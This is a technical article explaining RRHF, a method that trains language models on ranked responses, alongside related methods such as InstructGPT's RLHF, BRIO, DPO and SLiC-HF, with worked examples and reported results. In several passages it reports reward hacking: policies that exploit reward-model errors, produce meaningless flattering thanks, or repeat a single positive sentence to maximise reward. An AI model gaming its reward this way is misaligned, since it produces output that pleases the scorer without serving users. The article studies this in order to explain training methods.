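# RRHF and ranking losses in supervised fine-tuning for aligning language models

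## Background: learning from preferences and learning to rank

RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on several responses to the same prompt, ordered from better to worse by people or by a scoring model that imitates their judgments. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba and Tsinghua University proposed it in *RRHF* (2023) as a simpler replacement for the reinforcement learning that developers then used to make chat assistants helpful and safe. It combines ordinary supervised training with a ranking loss, a penalty that grows when the model scores a worse response above a better one. RRHF draws on earlier work in learning from human feedback, which produced the first widely used chat assistants, and in learning to rank, which developed around web search.

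### How a language model scores a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the part of the response that already exists, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. The product of several hundred numbers below one is minute, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

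log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is a response of n tokens. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, their product is 0.02 and the sum of their natural logarithms is −3.91. A sum nearer zero means a more probable response. Each further token adds a number that is zero or negative, so long responses tend to get lower sums than short ones, whatever their quality. Dividing the sum by n reduces this effect and gives the length-normalized log-probability, which is −1.30 in the example.

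A language model can compute the log-probability of a response written by a person or another model, as well as one it generated itself. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

### Supervised fine-tuning and what it leaves out

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns by predicting masked or future words in a huge amount of raw text (Xiao and Zhu, 2025, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. For example, given a prompt asking for the capital of France, it might respond with a question about the capital of Germany (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

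Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on example responses. Its loss is the negative of the log-probability above, so lowering the loss raises the probability of each token in the example. Pretraining uses the same loss, but in SFT developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns only to write responses.

A person comparing two mediocre replies to a prompt, one accurate but curt and the other friendly but wrong, can usually say which is better. SFT cannot use that preference because its loss contains one response at a time and can only raise that response's probability. Training on both replies raises the probability of both. If the model trains only on the better reply, the worse one is not in the loss, and its probability may fall, or may rise because replies to the same prompt often share wording. The model also learns to copy the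 better reply token by token, including its faults. Lambert similarly describes SFT as making per-token updates towards given text, whereas preference methods work on whole responses and include negative feedback, meaning examples of what to avoid.

One solution is to pay people to write excellent responses, but this is slow and expensive. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing a good one.

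### The three stages of learning from human feedback

The standard way to use such comparisons comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first applied SFT to the pretrained model GPT-3, using labelers' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

The second stage produced a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number for quality. For some 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses each. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one sitting yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, removed the final layer that produces token probabilities, and trained the network to output a score. The Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the scores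 to the labelers' choices:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeler's choice. In this example, it is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B. Both the probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would change neither.

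Preference labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Its reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on, and about 70% accurate for other labelers.

In the third stage the policy writes its own responses, to about 31,000 prompts that need no human labels. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty holds it near its starting point:

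total reward = r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write a response, the log-ratio is about 2.3, and the policy's reward falls by about 2.3β. The average of this log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

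The KL penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy can exploit its errors. To test how far this goes, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and scored it with the second. The two models agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave higher scores than the second, so part of the apparent progress was an artifact. It is less clear how much the KL penalty helps, since Bai and colleagues set its coefficient at only 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it.

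PPO in this form keeps four models in memory.

| Model | What it does | Do its weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses; the model that developers want to improve | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | No |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Value model | Estimates, at each token, how much reward is still to come | Yes |

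The value model, the least obvious of these, supplies a running baseline for the reward. A reward of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what responses to that prompt usually receive, and because it arrives only when the response is complete, it does not show which tokens deserve the credit. PPO compares the outcome with the baseline, and the difference, called the advantage, determines whether to raise or lower a token's probability. PPO also clips its updates. In the PPO runs that Yuan and colleagues used for comparison, once a token's probability had moved about 20% from its value when the response was sampled, moving it further brought no gain in the objective.

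The value model learns from the policy's current output, so its targets shift as the policy changes. It can be a separate network or an extra output attached to the policy. Yuan and colleagues criticized this setup for using too much memory and having many settings to tune. Both problems mattered more in 2023, when few groups outside the large companies had working PPO code. Post-training has since expanded well beyond the InstructGPT recipe. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert treats preference training as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

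### Learning to rank

Information retrieval has a similar problem, in which a system must learn from human judgments to put the document most relevant to a query first. Researchers began training models for this around 1990, and commercial search engines adopted them in the 2000s. The losses used to train these models fall into three groups, and a small example shows how they differ.

Suppose an assessor grades three web pages for one query, giving A a 2, B a 1 and C a 0. One model scores the pages 0.9, 1.1 and 0.2, which are close to the grades but put B above A. Another model scores them 12, 11 and 10, which are far from the grades but in the right order.

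A pointwise loss compares each page's score with its grade, one page at a time. A pairwise loss compares two pages and, in its simplest form, adds a penalty equal to the difference in scores whenever the lower-graded page has the higher score. A listwise loss depends on the whole list. One common version treats the correct order as a series of picks, with A picked first from all three pages and then B from the remaining two. At each pick, a page's chance is proportional to e raised to its score. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of picking the pages in the correct order.

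| Measure | Scores 0.9, 1.1, 0.2 | Scores 12, 11, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise: sum of squared errors (lower is better) | 1.26 | 300 |
| Pairwise: sum of wrong-way gaps (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Listwise: probability of the order A, B, C (higher is better) | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The first model has a much lower pointwise loss, although the second would be more useful to a person searching the web. Listwise losses can also weight mistakes at the top of the list more heavily than those at the bottom, which suits search because people rarely look far down. They have often outperformed pointwise and pairwise losses in search. When the list has only two items, the series of picks reduces to a single pick, whose probability is exactly the one given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

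The reward model in the InstructGPT recipe is already a ranking model. Its loss passes the difference between two scores through a logistic function, as does the loss of RankNet, a pairwise method that Microsoft Research invented in 2005 and that the Bing search engine used at its launch. However, the InstructGPT recipe does not apply such a loss to the policy.

### The HH dataset

Much of the early work on ranking losses for language models used Anthropic's helpful and harmless (HH) dataset of comparisons, which Bai and colleagues built in 2022. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models, most of them with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they picked one of two possible replies, and the conversation continued from there. Those working on helpfulness asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Those working on harmlessness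 tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the *more harmful* reply, so the other reply is the better one for training. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest expressed preference and treated the rest equally. Each entry therefore consists of the conversation so far, a chosen reply and a rejected reply.

The helpfulness data has three subsets, according to which models wrote the replies:

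- The base subset, with 44,000 comparisons, comes from an early model that behaved much as if it had a prompt full of helpful, honest and harmless dialogues in front of it.
- The rejection-sampling subset, with 52,000, comes from a system that drew several replies, usually 16, and used a reward model to select among them.
- The online subset, with 22,000, comes from models already trained with reinforcement learning, which Anthropic replaced about once a week for some five weeks.

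The harmlessness data has about 44,000 comparisons, all but 2,000 of them from the base stage. Because the two kinds of data are separate, developers can train on either or both. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers trained one set of models on the helpfulness data alone and another on the mixture. The choice matters, since Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other.

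In this dataset, "chosen" means only that a crowdworker preferred a reply to one alternative, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' picks only about 63% of the time. In the harmlessness data, the chosen reply is the less harmful of the two. Bai and colleagues concluded that this data teaches a model what to avoid but doesn't show what a thoughtful answer to a dangerous request would look like. Yuan and colleagues scored replies with a reward model trained on HH, where higher is better. The chosen replies averaged −1.24 and the rejected ones −1.48. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions, averaged −1.18 with no further training, but after SFT on the chosen replies it fell to −1.46, almost level with the rejected ones. These scores come from a reward model rather than from people, but they suggest that SFT on chosen replies can make a decent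 model worse.

A comparison may be sound even when neither reply is worth copying. For each prompt, HH ranks two replies. The InstructGPT recipe trains a reward model to turn such rankings into scores, then uses reinforcement learning to update the policy based on those scores. But the policy already assigns a log-probability to any response, and learning to rank offers losses that bring scores into line with a ranking. RRHF applies one of these losses to the policy's length-normalized log-probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared a month later, uses a different loss to similar ends. Both are attempts to train the policy directly on the kind of rankings people can supply.

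## How RRHF turns a ranking into a fine-tuning loss

RRHF adapts its loss from BRIO, a 2022 method for training models to summarize news articles. It keeps BRIO's way of scoring texts, simplifies the comparison between them, and changes which text the model learns to copy.

### BRIO and ranked summaries

A summarization dataset usually has one reference summary per article, so supervised training cannot teach a model which of two imperfect alternatives is better. This matters when the model generates summaries, commonly by beam search, which extends several partial drafts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. If the model gives a poor draft a higher probability than a good one, the search keeps the poor draft. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore trained summarizers to rank candidate summaries by quality.

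They started from a model that had already learned from reference summaries and had it generate 16 candidates for each article, using a form of beam search that favors variety. They ranked the candidates by ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words and phrases that a summary shares with the reference. Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs, and the ranking term adds up a penalty for each:

L_rank = Σ max(0, f(worse) − f(better) + margin)

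Here f is the summary's log-probability divided by a power of its length. This is a hinge loss, which is zero for a pair when the better summary's f exceeds the other's by at least the margin and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The margin is a constant λ times the number of places between the two summaries in the ranking, so for zero loss the top candidate must lead the second by at least λ and the sixteenth by at least 15λ.

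Liu and colleagues added this to the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the reference summary, which is the SFT loss under another name:

L = L_SFT + γ · L_rank

The number γ sets the weight of the ranking term. A model trained on the ranking term alone could no longer write summaries, because writing depends on getting each next token right and the ranking term compares only finished texts. It was still good at choosing among drafts from the original model. Training with both terms raised the ROUGE score for single words on CNN/DailyMail, a large set of news articles, from 44.29 to 47.78, a record at the time.

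### The algorithm

RRHF applies the same idea to a chat assistant. For each prompt, training goes as follows:

1. Collect k responses. They can come from the starting model, from other models or from people.
2. Get a reward for each response from a reward model or from human ratings.
3. Run the policy over each response and compute its score, the length-normalized log-probability pᵢ = log P(yᵢ | x) / nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of tokens.
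4. For every pair of responses with different rewards, compute max(0, p_worse − p_better), and add up the results to get the ranking term.
5. Add the SFT term, −log P(y_best | x), for the response with the highest reward.
6. Update the policy's weights to reduce the total.

In the standard version, the first two steps happen once, before training. In their experiments on the HH dataset, Yuan and colleagues mostly used six responses per prompt, four from the starting model and two from the dataset, which gives 15 pairs. With a single response there are no pairs, and RRHF reduces to SFT.

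The SFT term differs from BRIO's only in its target. BRIO trains on a human-written reference summary, but an open-ended chat prompt has no reference answer, so RRHF trains on the highest-ranked candidate. If all six candidates are bad, the policy learns to imitate the least bad one.

Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the policy scores them −1.2, −0.9 and −1.5. The policy ranks B first, although A has the highest reward. The table shows how to calculate the ranking term, and the last column adds a BRIO-style margin for comparison.

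| Pair (better, worse) | p_worse − p_better | RRHF penalty | Penalty with a margin, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A, C | −0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B, C | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Only A and B are out of order, so RRHF's ranking term is 0.3. With the margin, A and C also incur a penalty despite being in the right order, because A leads C by only 0.3 and a two-place gap in the ranking requires a lead of 0.4.

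Yuan and colleagues dropped the margin because λ takes time to tune and because they thought relative rank meant little in their setting. The second reason is plausible because four of their six candidates came from the same model, and two neighbors in the ranking might be almost equally good or far apart. They reported good results without a margin but did not report a comparison with one.

The loss also depends only on the order of the rewards. If B's reward were 0.89 instead of 0.4, the ranking term would still be 0.3, even though a reward model could easily misorder two responses with such close rewards. *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) accounts for the size of the gap by multiplying each pair's penalty by σ(r_better − r_worse), the logistic function of the difference in reward. This weight is close to 0.5 for a near tie and approaches 1 for a large gap.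 With B's reward at 0.4, the weight is 0.62, which cuts the penalty from 0.3 to 0.19. The correction is mild when rewards have a narrow range. One of the paper's ranking signals was the share of comparisons that a response won, which runs from 0 to 1, so the weight could never exceed 0.73.

*Offline RLHF Methods Need More Accurate Supervision Signals* (2024) also adds weights based on reward differences to RRHF and similar methods. It predicts each difference with a separate model that reads both responses together, on the grounds that a reward model scoring each response alone measures the difference poorly.

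### Why the score is an average

BRIO and RRHF both divide log-probability by length. Liu and colleagues justify this only briefly, saying it is standard when comparing outputs in neural text generation. If A in the example has 100 tokens and B has 20, their total log-probabilities are −120 and −18. Without dividing by length, the gap would be 102 instead of 0.3, and nearly all of it would come from A being longer.

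To close that gap by improving A alone, training would have to raise A's average from −1.2 to −0.18, and so its typical token probability from 0.30 to 0.84. Lowering B alone would mean pushing its average from −0.9 to −6, so that the policy assigned very low probabilities to B's ordinary words. Either change would be far too large for a modest preference for A. If the loss compares averages, A only has to gain 0.3 on B.

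With the average, a policy can rank two responses correctly and still be more likely to generate the worse one, because it generates text according to total probability. Suppose training brings A to −1.0 and B to −1.1, which satisfies the ranking term. Their totals are −100 and −22, so the policy is still far more likely to write B word for word than A. This doesn't necessarily mean that its answers tend to be short, because there are many more possible long ones.

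BRIO tunes the exponent on the length for each dataset, using 2.0 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.6 for XSum, a set of BBC articles with shorter summaries. RRHF fixes the exponent at 1.

### The gradient

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which each training step changes the policy. When a pair is out of order its penalty is simply p_worse − p_better, so with respect to the policy's weights:

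∇ max(0, p_worse − p_better) = ∇p_worse − ∇p_better, if p_worse > p_better
∇ max(0, p_worse − p_better) = 0, if p_worse < p_better

Training moves the weights against the gradient. It therefore raises the score of the better response and lowers the score of the worse one with equal force, until the two change places. Adding up all the pairs gives the total effect on one response:

∂L_rank/∂pᵢ = (better responses that i outscores) − (worse responses that outscore i)

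A negative value means training raises the score. In the example, the values are −1 for A, +1 for B and 0 for C. If the policy had scored the three in reverse order, the values would be −2 for A, +2 for C and 0 for B, because the two contributions to B's value would cancel.

In RRHF, a pair out of order by 0.001 produces as strong a push as one out of order by 3. The logistic loss that InstructGPT's developers used for their reward model instead weights the push by σ(p_worse − p_better). For A and B in the example, that weight would be 0.57, falling to 0.50 if they were level and 0.43 if A led by 0.3. It shrinks gradually as A's lead grows but never reaches zero. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, also derived RRHF's constant weight. They argued that it may be too large and that the best weight for the ranking term varies from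 task to task.

Leaving a pair alone once it is in order seems to help. When Hiss and colleagues removed the hinge from their variant, so that training kept pushing ordered pairs apart, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt fell from 39.75% to 36.56%. But without a margin, the ranking term for a pair drops to zero as soon as the better response scores even slightly higher, such as −1.049 for A against −1.050 for B. Once the whole list is in order, only the SFT term is active, so a step of RRHF is just a step of SFT on the best response.

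### Balancing the two terms

The ranking term cannot train a usable policy alone, because it depends only on differences between scores. A policy that scores A, B and C at −10.9, −11.2 and −11.5 ranks them correctly, but it gives A's tokens a typical probability of about 1 in 54,000 and will almost never write A. The SFT term prevents this by directly raising the probability of each token in the best response. When Hiss and colleagues removed it, their model's single-attempt success rate fell from 39.75% to 6.69%, a collapse much like the one in BRIO.

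How much weight each term should get is less clear. Liu and colleagues tested a wide range on CNN/DailyMail.

| Weight γ on BRIO's ranking term | ROUGE score for single words |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 44.29 |
| 0.1 | 45.08 |
| 1 | 46.01 |
| 10 | 47.22 |
| 100 | 47.78 |
| 1,000 | 46.83 |

The best weight was 100, and even 1,000 did better than 1. Following this result, Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 10 and 100, but reported, without giving figures, that both did worse than 1. Hiss and colleagues used a lower weight, 0.1, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

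These numbers seem to contradict each other because they are on different scales. A weight that works in one setup is therefore little help in choosing one for another. On CNN/DailyMail, BRIO divides the log-probability by the square of the length. For a summary of 60 tokens, this gives a score 60 times smaller than RRHF's average log-probability, so a weight of 100 in BRIO amounts to about 1.7 in RRHF. On XSum, BRIO divides by the length to the power of 0.6, so the same weight amounts to about 360 for a summary of 25 tokens. The number of candidates also matters because the ranking term is a sum over pairs. BRIO sums over 120 pairs and RRHF usually over 15, so at equal weights BRIO's ranking term can be several times larger.

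RRHF's own formula raises a similar problem. Yuan and colleagues write the SFT term as a sum over tokens, while the ranking term compares averages. If A has 100 tokens, the SFT term in the example is 120 and the ranking term is 0.3. The SFT push on each token of A is then 100 times as strong as the ranking push. Training software often averages the SFT loss over tokens instead, which would reduce the SFT term to 1.2 and make the two pushes equal. For a response of this length, a ranking weight of 1 with an averaged SFT term gives the same balance as a ranking weight of 100 with a summed one.

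One experiment in the RRHF paper makes averaging seem more likely. RRHF raised Alpaca's average reward on HH prompts from −1.18 to −1.03, while training only on the best response, without the ranking term, raised it to just −1.14. The ranking term thus accounted for 0.11 of the 0.15 gain, which would be surprising if it were only a hundredth as strong as the SFT term. The inference isn't certain, because only the ranking term makes worse responses less likely, and even a weak effect of that kind may matter. The choice of weight in a reimplementation depends on whether the loss is averaged.

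### What training costs

With offline sampling, RRHF keeps only the policy in memory during training, compared with PPO's four models, because the rewards are computed beforehand. Scoring new responses during training requires a second model, the reward model. RRHF adds about 30 lines of code to an ordinary fine-tuning script, and Yuan and colleagues found that it trained well with the same settings as SFT.

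Training a 7-billion-parameter model with RRHF took 4 to 6 hours on eight 80 GB Nvidia A100 GPUs. Generating the candidates took another 4 to 6 hours on the same machines, for a total of 8 to 12 hours. Yuan and colleagues give evidence that RRHF is simpler than PPO and uses less memory, but they did not report how long their PPO runs took, so it is unclear how much time RRHF saves.

RRHF uses more memory per prompt than PPO because it processes all the responses to a prompt together to compare them. Each GPU handled one prompt at a time, with its text cut off at 192 tokens, and combined the gradients from eight prompts before each update. The policy processes six responses per prompt, compared with one in SFT. Smaller research groups could still run RRHF. *Wombat* (GanjinZero, 2023), the guide to the released code, included a setting for a single A100 that moves part of the model out of GPU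 memory, which reduces the hardware needed but normally slows training.

### Doing without a KL penalty

RRHF can train with only one model partly because it has no KL penalty and so needs no reference model. Yuan and colleagues treated the penalty as necessary only for online sampling. This makes sense because PPO's policy can exploit the reward model's errors by generating new responses. With offline sampling, the candidates are fixed, so the policy cannot earn reward for any other text, and the ranking term has no further effect once the policy ranks the candidates in the right order.

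Their experiments with online sampling support the first half of the argument. They had Alpaca generate new candidates every 32 training steps, with no KL penalty. Its average reward rose to 0.34, compared with −1.02 for their comparable offline run, but the model had learned to produce "very friendly but meaningless" thanks and offers of help. The perplexity of its text, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, was 63.78, compared with 14.75 for the offline model. With a small KL penalty, online sampling still earned a better reward than the offline run (−0.86), with somewhat less fluent text (a perplexity of 19.76). However, the penalty required a reference model in addition to the policy and the reward model.

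The evidence that offline sampling is safe without a penalty is weaker. Offline training barely changed Alpaca's perplexity, which rose from 14.34 to 14.75. But when Yuan and colleagues started from LLaMA, the pretrained model on which Alpaca is based, the same procedure raised perplexity from 20.78 to 67.12, higher than in the online run that went wrong. The missing penalty may not be the main cause, since PPO also raised LLaMA's perplexity, to 42.53, while RRHF starting from LLaMA with candidates from plain beam search lowered it to 17.03. Still, fixed candidates alone did not keep the model's writing fluent.

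A model can also fail without its perplexity rising. In a smaller experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews, with a reward for positive sentiment. Online sampling without a KL penalty brought the reward to 0.990, near the maximum, while perplexity stayed at 32.08, almost the same as with a penalty. The model kept completing reviews with the same sentence, calling the film great and recommending it to anyone. A fluent sentence has a low perplexity however often the model repeats it. Alpaca's steady perplexity therefore shows that its text remained fluent, but doesn't show that the policy stayed close to where it started.

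RRHF's loss doesn't refer to the starting model, so little keeps the policy close to that model if the ranking is wrong. Hiss and colleagues tested this indirectly in 2026 with a more recent model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Before training, they drew eight responses to each question, kept only the questions where all eight were correct, and ranked the responses by signs of quality. They then trained one copy of the model with their RRHF variant and another with DPO, whose loss compares the policy with a reference model.

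| Source of the ranking | GSM8K problems solved in one attempt, DPO | RRHF variant |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model's judgments | 75.5% | 70.3% |
| The model's own certainty about each token | 71.2% | 70.5% |
| Random order | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| The model's own judgments | 69.3% | 55.4% |

The untrained model solved 67.8%. Training on a random ranking left DPO's score almost unchanged but lowered the RRHF variant's by three points. Ranking by the model's own judgments, which tended slightly to disagree with the stronger model's, lowered the RRHF variant's score by twelve. Hiss and colleagues suggested that DPO did better because its loss limits how far the policy can move, whereas their variant had only the SFT term to restrain it. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because DPO trained on only the best and worst response to each question, while the RRHF variant used all eight. On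 a simpler task, long sums of additions and subtractions, the RRHF variant did better. With responses ranked by the model's certainty, it raised the success rate from 10.6% to 29.3%, while DPO reached only 16.3%.

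## What supplies the ranking

RRHF's loss requires a ranking of each prompt's candidate responses, and it works the same way whatever the source of that ranking. The source therefore determines what the policy learns to favor, and it often accounts for much of the cost. Sources differ in their inputs and in how completely they rank the responses.

| Ranking signal | Input | Order it gives |
|---|---|---|
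| Human choices | Two or more responses to a prompt | A winner, or a ranked list |
| Reward model | One response at a time | A full list, sorted by score |
| Pairwise ranking model | Two responses at once | A winner for each pair |
| AI judge | Responses and written criteria | A list, often with ties |
| Overlap with a reference text | A response and a human-written example | A full list |
| Test of correctness | A response and a known answer or unit tests | Passes above failures, with ties in each group |
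| Label-free rules | Facts about the candidates, such as which model wrote them | A pair or a full list |

### Human choices and reward models

People's choices are the most direct signal, but they are slow and expensive to collect, noisy, and limited to responses that someone has read. The last limit matters most for RRHF, because crowdworkers had compared only one of the 15 pairs it usually forms for each HH prompt. To order the rest by hand, Yuan and colleagues would have had to pay people to read four new responses for every prompt, and to pay again whenever they changed how they sampled candidates.

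RRHF's main experiments removed the PPO stage but still used a reward model to rank responses, a public one trained on the HH comparisons. Someone still had to collect human choices and train a scorer on them. Computing the scores before training saves memory but leaves the policy just as dependent on the scorer's judgments. The reward model is unnecessary only when the ranking comes from another source, such as human choices used directly or test results.

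A reward model takes little compute, with one call per response, and can score any text, but its scores can be wrong. Yuan and colleagues' model agreed with the crowdworkers on 68.5% of held-out comparisons. In RRHF as they describe it, the reward model's scores also order the two replies from the dataset, so it probably reversed some of the crowdworkers' choices. Reversing a choice isn't always harmful, since some of the choices were mistakes.

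To compare RRHF and PPO fairly, Yuan and colleagues also graded the finished policies with this reward model, since both methods had trained against it. But a policy that has learned the reward model's errors gets a higher grade for them, so the average rewards measure how well each method fits the reward model, and only indirectly how much people would like the results.

### SLiC-HF and pairwise rankers

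People judge responses by comparing them, but a reward model has to score each response separately. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether converting comparisons into scores loses information. The test used Reddit post summarization, with 64,000 human comparisons that OpenAI had collected earlier for summaries by other models.

SLiC-HF trained two scorers from the same 11-billion-parameter model, T5-XXL. The first was a reward model that read a post with one summary and output "Good" or "Bad", and its score was the probability of "Good". The second was a pairwise ranker that read a post with two summaries and output "A" or "B". On held-out comparisons, the ranker was 73.2% accurate and the reward model 71.3%.

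Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on reference summaries and had it write eight summaries per post. Each scorer ranked these candidates, and the policy was trained on the resulting pairs with a hinge loss similar to RRHF's. A third version was trained directly on the human comparisons instead of on scored candidates. The win rate in the table is the share of posts for which the pairwise ranker preferred the policy's summary to the human-written reference. The references averaged 27 words.

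| Training | Words per summary | Win rate over references |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on references | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Further SFT on summaries that people preferred | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| Further SFT on the best of eight, chosen by the reward model | 27.7 | 63.2% |
| Further SFT on the best of eight, chosen by the pairwise ranker | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF on human pairs | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF on candidates ordered by the reward model | 38.4 | 82.4% |
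| SLiC-HF on candidates ordered by the pairwise ranker | 38.0 | 86.2% |

The choice of scorer mattered much less than whether the policy was trained on comparisons. Switching from SFT on the best candidate to a ranking loss raised the win rate by 21 points when the pairwise ranker supplied the order. Replacing the reward model with the pairwise ranker raised it by about 4 points. This smaller gain is less certain because the pairwise ranker was grading a policy trained on the ranker's own output. The gap between the two scorers narrowed to 2 points when the SFT term used the best candidate instead of the reference summary.

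Training directly on human pairs did almost as well and took little more compute than ordinary fine-tuning. However, the summaries kept getting longer throughout training, even as the loss fell. Zhao and colleagues suspected a mismatch between the policy's own summaries and those in the human pairs, which other models had written. To get the 82.9% result, they used the pairwise ranker to pick the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training), so even this version relied on a trained scorer to decide when to stop.

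Human raters confirmed the main result. For each of 100 posts, three raters chose among the reference summary and the summaries from three models. They picked the SLiC-HF summary 73% of the time, the reference 13%, and the summaries from SFT and from further SFT 5% each. They also rated 96.6% of the SLiC-HF summaries factual, compared with 94% to 95% for the others.

The comparison with PPO is less clear. Zhao and colleagues used summaries that OpenAI had published from a 6-billion-parameter PPO model instead of running PPO themselves.

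| Zhao and colleagues' model | OpenAI's model | Raters' preference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 56% to 44% | No |
| SLiC-HF with the reward model | PPO | 56% to 44% | No |
| SLiC-HF with the pairwise ranker | PPO | 66% to 34% | Yes |

With the reward model, SLiC-HF beat PPO by the same margin as its SFT model had beaten OpenAI's SFT model, so the result doesn't show that SLiC-HF improved its starting model more than PPO did. SLiC-HF did better with the pairwise ranker, but its summaries averaged 36.9 words to PPO's 33.0, and the two methods performed about equally well on summaries of similar length. That is still a good result for a policy about an eighth the size of OpenAI's.

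Ranking before training also has practical advantages. SLiC-HF and PPO both needed roughly a million sampled summaries. PPO updates the policy after every batch, and sampling has to wait for each update. SLiC-HF samples everything from one fixed model, so developers can sample in parallel on as many machines as they have. Like RRHF, it also trains with a single model in memory.

A pairwise ranker can need many calls to produce a complete order. Zhao and colleagues ran a knockout tournament, which needs only seven calls for eight candidates but leaves 21 of the 28 possible pairs uncompared. In *LiPO*, a Google study of ranking losses, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) compared every response with every other and scored each by its average probability of winning. The number of comparisons then grows with the square of the list's length. A pairwise ranker can also favor A over B, B over C and C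 over A, a problem that reward models don't have, but the averages still give an order.

### AI judges and Wombat

A general-purpose language model can rank responses from written instructions, which avoids collecting comparisons or training a scorer. Yuan and colleagues tried this with Wombat, a chat model they trained on the 52,000 prompts from Alpaca's training set. They collected five responses to each prompt, two from ChatGPT and one each from Alpaca, LLaMA and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. ChatGPT then gave each response a score from 1 to 5 for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety.

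The reward was the sum of the four scores. Because these sums are whole numbers from 4 to 20, they often tie, and RRHF's ranking term skips tied pairs. Yuan and colleagues' software extracted usable scores for 46,000 of the prompts. Training started from Alpaca and took four hours on eight A100 GPUs.

They compared Wombat with three other models on 80 questions from the test set of Vicuna, another chat model.

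| Opponent | Opponent's total score | Wombat's total score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 567 | 616 |
| Alpaca trained on ChatGPT's responses | 574 | 612 |
| ChatGPT | 669 | 548 |

Wombat beat both versions of Alpaca but lost clearly to ChatGPT. Yuan and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to weaker logical reasoning, and they took Wombat's lead over the second Alpaca as proof that RRHF easily outperforms SFT. That comparison is the most relevant one because both models had learned from ChatGPT's writing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RRHF. Wombat had more training, since it started from a model that had already been through SFT on the same prompts. Its lead of 38 points over 80 questions is also less than half a point per question.

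ChatGPT wrote two of the five responses in every list it scored. Yuan and colleagues did not report how often it ranked one of its own first. If it nearly always did, Wombat's SFT term mostly trained Wombat to copy ChatGPT, and the ranking term trained it to rank the weaker models' responses lower. The instructions also affect what a judge rewards. Here they defined safety as refusing sexual or criminal requests, which gives the judge little basis for a safety score when the question is harmless.

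AI judging is cheaper than human labeling, but it can still be expensive for large datasets. For Tülu 3, an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers had GPT-4o score responses to 271,000 prompts. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, 2025) put the cost at about $10,000, or roughly four cents per prompt.

### Reference texts and agreement among candidates

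BRIO ranks summaries by their overlap with a reference summary, measured by ROUGE, which takes almost no compute and needs no trained scorer. But a summary doesn't score higher for being better than the reference, and accurate summaries that use different words score lower. Zhao and colleagues noted that when earlier researchers used reinforcement learning to raise scores of this kind, people liked the results less.

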